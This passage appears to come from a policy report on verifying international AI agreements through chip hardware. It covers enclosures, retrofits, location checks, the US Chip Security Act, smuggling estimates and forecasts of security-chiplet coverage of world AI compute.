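An enclosure protects the other measures. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it, and the one in the flexHEG design would also wipe the secret keys. Seals and cameras already exist, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to design. Repairs are a practical difficulty. At the failure rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3.1, a million H100s would have about 300 failures a day. If one failure in ten required a technician to open the server, inspectors would have to witness or review 30 openings a day.

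The table gives the time from a decision to the first usable version. Durations marked as assumed have no published basis.

| Retrofit | Time to first use | Basis | What a state could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software using existing keys | Available for Blackwell and Rubin | NVIDIA | What a genuine chip computes between checks |
| Firmware update | 3 to 6 months | Assumed | Chips whose owners refuse the update |
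| Seals and cameras | A few months | Assumed; Scher and Thiergart think inspections and cameras could start immediately | What the sealed servers compute |
| Network limit | About a year | Assumed, from "minor modifications" | Training within one group |
| Management module | 12 to 18 months | Assumed | The GPU's work, behind false sensor readings |
| Plug-in guarantee processor | Under 2 years, then installation | Scher and Thiergart | Anything that stays inside the package |
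| Enclosure that wipes its keys | 2 to 3 years | Assumed | What the chips compute, unless another device checks |

Installation adds to these times. A million accelerators in servers of eight would fill 125,000 servers. If a two-person team needed an hour for each server, 100 teams working 40 hours a week would take 31 weeks. A plug-in guarantee processor that a vendor began designing in January 2027 might therefore reach a million accelerators by mid-2029, about when the first security chiplets would ship in the middle case. But the plug-in device would also cover chips bought before then.

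### The case for separate verification hardware

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and co-authors at RAND and elsewhere, favors combining several independent checks, or layers. One layer would be features built into the accelerator. These would give the clearest view of the chip's work, but the paper points to unsolved technical problems. Without a major effort, built-in mechanisms would probably still have unfixable flaws that could force states to replace millions of chips.

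Two further layers use separate devices. Network taps would copy the data that accelerators exchange, including the small programs they run, and a trusted computer would check that the data match the work the owner declared. Analog sensors would measure physical quantities such as power draw, which inspectors would use to estimate how much computing the site did in total. They would then re-run samples of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides had secured, and check that the declared jobs accounted for the total.

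The main advantage of an external device is that a mistake costs less to fix. Suppose inspectors find an unfixable flaw in a security chiplet after vendors have built it into a million accelerators at $30,000 each. Replacing the accelerators would cost $30 billion. If the flaw were instead in an external device that cost a hypothetical $5,000 per eight-GPU server, replacing every device would cost $625 million. Designers could also make the device simple enough for both sides to vet.

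External devices have weaknesses too. According to Baker and colleagues, the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chip, so the versions that are easiest to retrofit would be weaker. Power readings are also imprecise. If they were accurate to within 5%, a site with 100,000 H100s could hide undeclared work on 5,000 of them, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a year at a third of peak speed. The group expects that states could get around both the built-in and the external layers until research makes substantial progress. Its other three layers (whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence) are closer to ready, but their value depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

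### The Chip Security Act

Governments have so far focused on tracking where chips are. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would make exporters use a "chip security mechanism" to check that advanced chips have not been diverted to countries such as China. The mechanism need not be in the chip. CBO (2026), the budget office of the US Congress, says that it could consist of on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that a House committee passed the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. That version did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and it allowed the government to waive some rules.

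Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, quotes the deadlines in that version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would have one year after enactment to require mechanisms that were feasible when the law passed and to write a rule on reporting suspected diversion and tampering. An earlier draft allowed 180 days for each. The department would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more to require them if it chose to.

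If the bill became law in December 2026 with those deadlines unchanged, basic checks would be due by December 2027 and any stronger ones by December 2030. The first deadline is far too early for a new die. One could in principle be ready by the second, but a vendor that waited for the assessment in December 2028 and then needed 31 months would ship in July 2031, seven months late.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, later said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review, notes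 that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. A few weeks later, NVIDIA decided to require Fleet Intelligence abroad, which supports Foster's account, at least for location checks by software.

The bill is close to becoming law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to keep it in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Her sources said the text had changed little. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed the annual defence bill every year for half a century.

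### How location checks work, and what they leave out

The most common technical proposal is to locate a chip by timing its replies. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a question and receives a signed answer six milliseconds later, the round trip was at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is within 600 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay an answer but cannot speed it up. He could still fake the chip's location by copying its secret key onto a device near the server, and Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security problem.

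Checking a chip's location by its response time is less reliable near a border. If network equipment adds two milliseconds of delay, a server in Hanoi has to accept answers that could have come from 200 kilometres away, and part of China is within that distance.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged location methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were. It favoured timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads, over inventory software, video inspections and chips sent in by mail. It called the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warned that the shortcomings had received too little attention. CSET would let companies choose their own method at first, whereas the Chip Security Act, as Rehman reads it, would give that choice to the Commerce Department. CSET also wants a certified third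 party to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, but NVIDIA runs Fleet Intelligence itself.

Even perfect location data would give a treaty partner only a small part of the information it needs. An American GPU in Virginia is where it should be whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model. TecnoAndroid notes that a company can also rent a chip abroad without importing anything, so the chip's location does not identify its user. The Act covers only chips that leave the United States, while a treaty would have to cover those that stay. The Act is also designed to catch smugglers, and a government has far more resources than a smuggler for extracting keys, as well as having the data centres on its own territory.

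### Declaring, moving and destroying old chips

A treaty could start by requiring each state to declare its accelerators by serial number and site. Inspectors would compare these lists with vendors' sales records and visit sites at random. Rehman objects that the House text asks only for "periodic" audits, which give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive. The text would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of where every exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Rehman thinks this record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

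Inspectors would need to check that servers are genuine as well as count them. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that US prosecutors allege smugglers used replica servers to fool inspections. Inspectors could have each sampled GPU sign a random message with its factory key, which a replica could not do. If 1% of a site's servers were replicas, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

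Chips that a state never declared are harder to find. Suppose a state could hide 2% of 15 million H100e despite sales records. Those 300,000 H100e, running at a third of their peak speed, could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about six days. An inventory would therefore make a large secret fleet harder to assemble, but it could not rule out a single large run.

Consolidating older chips in a few inspected sites would make seals, cameras and network limits easier to maintain. Scher and Thiergart say that centralising and tracking existing chips has to start early. A million H100s would need about 1.4 gigawatts, including cooling and the rest of the data centre, so their owners could not move them into just any free space. Most of the effort would probably go into the smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips could be used together for one large run,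 so a treaty could not safely ignore small sites.

Governments could agree to retire old chips, checking each one's key and then destroying it while the other side's inspectors watched. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed missiles in front of each other's inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. A million H100s cost about $25 billion new, and many would still have years of service left. Replacing their 8-bit computing power with 400,000 chips of the B200's speed and price would cost about $15 billion, or 1.5% of a year's AI capital spending, and would cut electricity use for the same work by about a third. But the replacements would need security chiplets, and nobody makes such chips yet. Until someone does, owners who destroyed their H100s would either lose the computing power or replace it with more uncovered chips.

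## What share of the world's AI compute would be covered, year by year?

If all five vendors decided in January 2027 to add security chiplets, coverage would reach about 25% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2030 and 64% at the end of 2032. If they waited until January 2029, coverage would reach only 24% at the end of 2032. In either case, the compute not covered at the end of 2032 would be at least 30 times all the compute vendors had sold by the end of 2025.

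### Two published estimates

Petrie and Aarne estimate a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. They allow one to four years to add the hardware to all leading accelerator designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older chips. The displacement figure comes from an Epoch AI analysis of past NVIDIA generations and measures the time until the old generation is no longer useful for developing frontier models, the most capable of their day. The old chips could still do plenty of other work.

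If the fleet grows 2.3-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for NVIDIA's compute, the old chips' share falls to about 11% after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. Petrie and Aarne warn that slower growth would lengthen the wait, but they don't say by how much. At 1.5-fold growth, the share would take 5.5 years to fall to 11% and eight years to fall to 4%, which would make the total 6.5 to 12 years.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a more optimistic estimate of two to five years for new chips with stronger security. This includes the time to "saturate the compute stock", but the paper doesn't break the estimate down. Elsewhere, Scher and Thiergart write that more secure chips would probably take at least two years to develop, and over a year more to become a large fraction of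 all compute. Together, these steps would take more than three years, so two years would be enough only if the change were modest or the design had begun in advance.

The estimates disagree largely because they use different thresholds for completion. If "a large fraction" means half, a fleet growing 2.5-fold a year reaches it about 15 months after the first covered shipment, including the delay from a one-year production ramp. Displacing old chips from frontier work requires a much higher covered share. Neither estimate accounts for vendors that refuse to take part.

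### Who makes the world's compute, and who owns it

The table starts from the shipments in the last quarter of 2025 listed in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Epoch AI tracks the same five vendors and says they account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. The last column assumes that all other makers together supply 5%.

| Vendor | Shipments, Q4 2025 (H100e) | Share of the five | Assumed share of world compute |
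|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 2,960,000 | 66% | 62% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% | 20% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% | 3% |
| Others | Not counted | – | 5% |

These shares will change. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, which would be about three-quarters of the world's new compute if total sales come to roughly 30 million. A larger NVIDIA share doesn't change total coverage as long as NVIDIA and its rivals all take part on the same schedule. Huawei's 3% is probably too high. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei's output would fall from about 5% of NVIDIA's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on aggressive assumptions about Huawei's production.

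In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter and Chinese companies' share at just over 5%. That 5% excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

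### Building the forecast

Coverage depends on how many vendors take part and how much of their older compute remains:

coverage = participating vendors' share × (1 − legacy compute's remaining share)

Vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Sales of 30 million in 2026 would bring the total to 50 million, a 2.5-fold increase. The central growth path assumes the total grows 2.5-fold again in 2027, doubles in both 2028 and 2029, and grows 1.5-fold a year from 2030, as power and money become harder to find.

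With the middle lead times estimated earlier, a decision in January 2027 leads to first shipments in autumn 2029 for NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, and in November 2030 for Huawei. The forecast assumes that covered chips make up 5% of each vendor's sales in the calendar year of its launch, 75% in the next year and 100% after that, which roughly matches a steady one-year ramp starting in October. It also assumes that every vendor's fleet grows at the same rate as the world total. Like Epoch AI's totals, it does not subtract retired chips.

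The table compares four scenarios:

- **Early agreement:** all five vendors decide in January 2027.
- **TSMC's customers only:** NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon decide in January 2027, and Huawei stays out.
- **Late decision:** all five decide in January 2029, so the four American vendors ship in autumn 2031 and Huawei in late 2032.
- **Slow growth:** all five decide in January 2027, but the world total only doubles in 2027, grows 1.5-fold in each of the next two years, and grows 1.25-fold a year from 2030.

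Each cell gives coverage at the end of the year, followed in brackets by the uncovered remainder in millions of H100e.

| End of | World total, central path | Early agreement | TSMC's customers only | Late decision | Slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 125 million | 0% (125) | 0% (125) | 0% (125) | 0% (100) |
| 2028 | 250 million | 0% (250) | 0% (250) | 0% (250) | 0% (150) |
| 2029 | 500 million | 2% (489) | 2% (489) | 0% (500) | 2% (222) |
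| 2030 | 750 million | 25% (566) | 25% (566) | 0% (750) | 15% (239) |
| 2031 | 1.1 billion | 48% (587) | 47% (596) | 2% (1,108) | 31% (243) |
| 2032 | 1.7 billion | 64% (615) | 62% (641) | 24% (1,281) | 44% (247) |
| 2033 | 2.5 billion | 74% (658) | 72% (709) | 47% (1,330) | 54% (253) |
| 2034 | 3.8 billion | 81% (721) | 79% (810) | 63% (1,393) | 62% (260) |
| 2035 | 5.7 billion | 86% (816) | 83% (962) | 74% (1,488) | 69% (268) |

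The 2032 row shows how the numbers arise. On the central path, the world total at the end of that year is

50 × 2.5 × 2 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1,687.5 million H100e

To find the legacy share of the four American vendors, treat their fleet as if it were the whole world's and then scale it down to their 92%. The world total is 250 million H100e at the end of 2028, all of it uncovered. Sales in 2029 are another 250 million, of which 95% are uncovered. Sales in 2030 are also 250 million, of which 25% are uncovered:

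250 + 0.95 × 250 + 0.25 × 250 = 550 million

550 ÷ 1,687.5 = 32.6%

The four vendors therefore contribute 92% × (1 − 32.6%) = 62.0 points of coverage. Huawei starts a year later, so its legacy share is higher:

500 + 0.95 × 250 + 0.25 × 375 = 831 million

831 ÷ 1,687.5 = 49.3%

It contributes 3% × (1 − 49.3%) = 1.5 points, which brings the total to 63.5%, or 64% after rounding. The same steps give the totals for the other three scenarios.

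| End of 2032 | Early agreement | TSMC's customers only | Late decision | Slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World total, million H100e | 1,687.5 | 1,687.5 | 1,687.5 | 439.5 |
| Legacy share, four American vendors | 32.6% | 32.6% | 73.9% | 53.5% |
| Their contribution, in points | 62.0 | 62.0 | 24.0 | 42.7 |
| Legacy share, Huawei | 49.3% | Not taking part | 98.3% | 67.4% |
| Its contribution, in points | 1.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
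| Coverage | 64% | 62% | 24% | 44% |

At the B200's efficiency, the 5.7 billion H100e on the central path and the data centres around them would draw about 5.4 terawatts, more than all the world's power stations now generate on average. Unless accelerators became many times more efficient, growth would slow in the later years and coverage would move towards the last column. Money looks like less of an obstacle. If the cost of an H100e kept falling by 23% a year, annual chip spending on the central path would rise from roughly $440 billion in 2026 to $2.6 trillion in 2035.

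If owners scrapped a tenth of the remaining legacy compute each year from the end of 2030, coverage at the end of 2035 would be 89% instead of 86% under early agreement, and 77% instead of 69% under slow growth.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the next table changes one assumption in the early-agreement scenario. When that assumption is the launch date, it shifts for all four American vendors together, although Amazon's longer gap between chip generations could delay its launch by another year and lower coverage by about one percentage point.

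| Change | Coverage, end of 2032 | Uncovered, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 615 |
| Decision in January 2028 | 47% | 887 |
| Decision in January 2029 | 24% | 1,281 |
| Lead time of 18 months | 78% | 375 |
| Lead time of 43 months | 47% | 887 |
| World total grows 2.5-fold in 2028 and 2029 | 64% | 958 |
| World total doubles each year from 2030 | 80% | 800 |
| Slow growth path | 44% | 247 |
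| Huawei stays out | 62% | 641 |
| Google stays out | 50% | 843 |
| NVIDIA stays out | 22% | 1,321 |

A one-year delay, whether from a late decision or slow engineering, pushes the launch back by one chip generation. This lowers coverage at the end of 2032 by 16 percentage points. The loss shrinks to five points by the end of 2035, because new chips eventually provide far more compute than older ones with or without the delay.

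A missing vendor keeps lowering coverage over time, because its new chips are uncovered too. Without NVIDIA, coverage would be only 30% at the end of 2035. Even with all five vendors, it can't pass 95% until the smaller makers join. The decision date and NVIDIA's participation therefore matter about equally for a treaty that must work by the early 2030s, while NVIDIA's participation matters most for one with a longer horizon. Without Huawei, world coverage would be only two points lower, but that figure understates Huawei's importance to a treaty with China.

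Faster growth in 2028 and 2029 barely changes the percentage covered, as the displacement formula implies, but adds about 340 million H100e of uncovered compute. Doubling each year from 2030 would bring coverage to 80% at the end of 2032, but power would have to expand even faster than in the central path.

### The uncovered remainder

At the end of 2035, the slow-growth scenario has lower coverage (69%) than the early-agreement scenario (86%), but a third as much uncovered compute. A treaty partner worried about a secret training run would probably prefer the slow-growth scenario.

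Even when a high percentage of compute is covered, the uncovered amount can be very large. The smaller makers' 5% alone would be 285 million H100e at the end of 2035, about 14 times all the compute sold by the end of 2025. If a state secretly gathered 1% of the uncovered compute at the end of 2032 under early agreement, it would have about six million H100e. At a third of their peak 8-bit speed, those chips could finish a training run of 10^28 operations in about four weeks. That run would be 100 times the 10^26-operation threshold used in the earlier examples.

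Each year of delay adds more uncovered compute than the one before, because vendors sell more chips every year. If the American vendors launched in 2028, about 375 million H100e would remain uncovered at the end of 2032. A launch in 2029 would leave 615 million uncovered, a launch in 2030 about 887 million, and a launch in 2031 nearly 1.3 billion. Delaying the launch from 2029 to 2030 adds roughly 270 million, more than 13 times all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

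Uncertainty about the total matters for the same reason. Epoch AI says that most of its 90% confidence intervals for individual chip types and quarters extend from the central estimate by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. At the end of 2032, a 1% error in the world total would be 17 million H100e.

### Coverage inside each country

For two governments that mainly want to check each other, the relevant measure is coverage in each country. If only TSMC's customers took part, world coverage would reach 83% in 2035, but coverage inside China might stay close to zero. The American government could then verify almost no Chinese compute, even though the Chinese government could verify most American compute. China would have covered chips only if it imported new ones from American vendors, and NVIDIA's current forecasts assume no data-centre computing sales there.

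Huawei's participation would not fix this quickly. Huawei had sold roughly 1.5 million H100e of its recent chips by the end of 2026. If it made 1 million H100e a year from 2027 to 2035, the output that Epoch AI expects Chinese memory to support by 2028, it would have about 5.5 million uncovered H100e in service when its first security chiplets arrived in late 2030. After five more years of sales at the same pace, only about 45% of its fleet would be covered by the end of 2035. The central path has 85% coverage for Huawei because it assumes that Huawei's fleet grows as fast as the world's.

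Higher output would raise that 45%. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to keep growing after 2028, but more memory in 2029 and early 2030 would also mean more uncovered chips. Capping China's production of uncovered chips before the launch would therefore matter more than a similar cap in the United States, where faster growth reduces older chips' share of total compute.

### Covering the largest users first

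World totals also include a lot of compute that isn't used for frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together they used 20% to 30% of the compute then operating. Epoch AI puts operating compute at 12 to 16 million H100e, less than the total delivered because new chips take months to install. These three and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, the five richest developers, probably had less than half of the world's total. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open models and other software. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative.

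Vendors could send covered chips to frontier developers first and leave other customers with older ones. The table shows the effect under early agreement if frontier developers received every covered chip until all their compute was covered. It uses three possible values for their share of world compute.

| Frontier developers' share of world compute | Their coverage, end of 2030 | Their coverage, end of 2031 |
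|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% | 100% |
| 40% | 61% | 100% |
| 80% | 31% | 60% |
| No priority for anyone | 25% | 48% |

Giving frontier developers priority would bring full frontier coverage forward by years if they still used 30% or 40% of the world's compute around 2030. But their share is rising, and priority would help much less if they used most of the world's compute. In a simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and that their compute grows a third faster than the world's. Their share then doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five, by the end of 2030.

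Such a rule would be fairly easy to administer. Frontier developers rent most of their chips from a few large cloud companies, so the five American owners with 71% of the world's compute could decide where the covered chips go. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented compute to the cloud company rather than its customer, so inspectors would need records of use as well as ownership.

Frontier training would shift to covered hardware soon after vendors started selling it, because developers that want to keep up must move to the newest chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the largest data centre has more than ten times the computing power of the one that held the record two years earlier.

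Whether this is enough depends on what the treaty limits. If it aims to keep one country from pulling ahead of the other, covering the largest and newest clusters matters most, because nobody can lead for long on old hardware. If it bans any run above a fixed number of operations, old chips remain dangerous wherever they are. Giving frontier developers priority for new chips might even make the old ones harder to monitor, by moving them from a few large sites to many smaller owners.

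### Chips missing from the count

Any estimate of coverage depends on knowing where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's compute and a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports say smugglers diverted, almost 300,000 H100e, and adjusted for undetected cases by assuming that investigators find about a quarter, which gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about what reporters and prosecutors miss. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports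 from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Smuggled chips are included in the world total because vendors report selling them, but they are recorded in the wrong country. If the same 3% had been smuggled by the end of 2032 on the central path, about 50 million H100e would not be where inspectors expected. The forecast would count any of those chips with security chiplets as covered, even though a chiplet that only signs reports is no use to inspectors if the owner never connects it. A chiplet that stops the accelerator unless it receives regular approval would solve this problem, but it would also be the kill switch that NVIDIA opposes.

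Secretly made chips would not appear in sales data. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments should track chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones. If inspectors missed a factory, the estimate of the world's AI compute would be too low, which would overstate the share covered.

### Filling the early years with retrofits

Security chiplets cover no compute before late 2029 in any of the four scenarios, so coverage before then depends on retrofits. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing hardware would take one to three years, compared with two to five for new chips. They expect a retrofit that only reports a chip's location to take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and install.

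In 2027 and 2028, the most widely available measure would be software that uses the keys already inside NVIDIA's Blackwell and Rubin chips. NVIDIA had sold about 5 million H100e of older chips by late 2025, so nearly all of its compute at the end of 2027 should be Blackwell or newer. If every owner enrolled, the software could check the identity and firmware of up to 58% of the world's compute, but the GPUs enrolled at the end of 2026 amount to only about 0.5%.

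A plug-in guarantee processor would do more, because it could monitor each accelerator's external traffic. The table assumes that the governments pay for one in January 2027 and that installation starts two years later. Technicians would then have fitted it to a third of the participating vendors' uncovered compute by the end of 2029, two-thirds by the end of 2030 and 90% from the end of 2031. This is slower than the one year that Scher and Thiergart allow for production and installation.

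| End of | Early agreement, chiplets alone | With plug-in devices | Late decision, chiplets alone | With plug-in devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2% | 33% | 0% | 32% |
| 2030 | 25% | 72% | 0% | 63% |
| 2031 | 48% | 90% | 2% | 86% |
| 2032 | 64% | 92% | 24% | 88% |

With the plug-in device, a late decision on chiplets would reduce coverage much less. At the end of 2032, total coverage would differ by only four percentage points between the two scenarios, compared with 40 for chiplets alone. Installing the devices would be a large but not impossible effort. If the average accelerator were as fast as a Rubin, two-thirds of the uncovered compute at the end of 2030 would be about 40 million accelerators in 5 million eight-GPU servers. At an hour per server, 1,200 two-person teams would need two years. Manufacturers could save some of that work by fitting the device to new servers at the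 factory.

The combined percentages include both plug-in devices and side-link chiplets, which have different blind spots, and plug-in devices are also easier to detach from the accelerator. If a treaty required an interlock on the memory path, neither would count, and coverage would start from zero when that harder design shipped. If the interlock were in the memory's base dies, NVIDIA's first covered product would probably be its 2030 product, a year later than the early-agreement scenario assumes.
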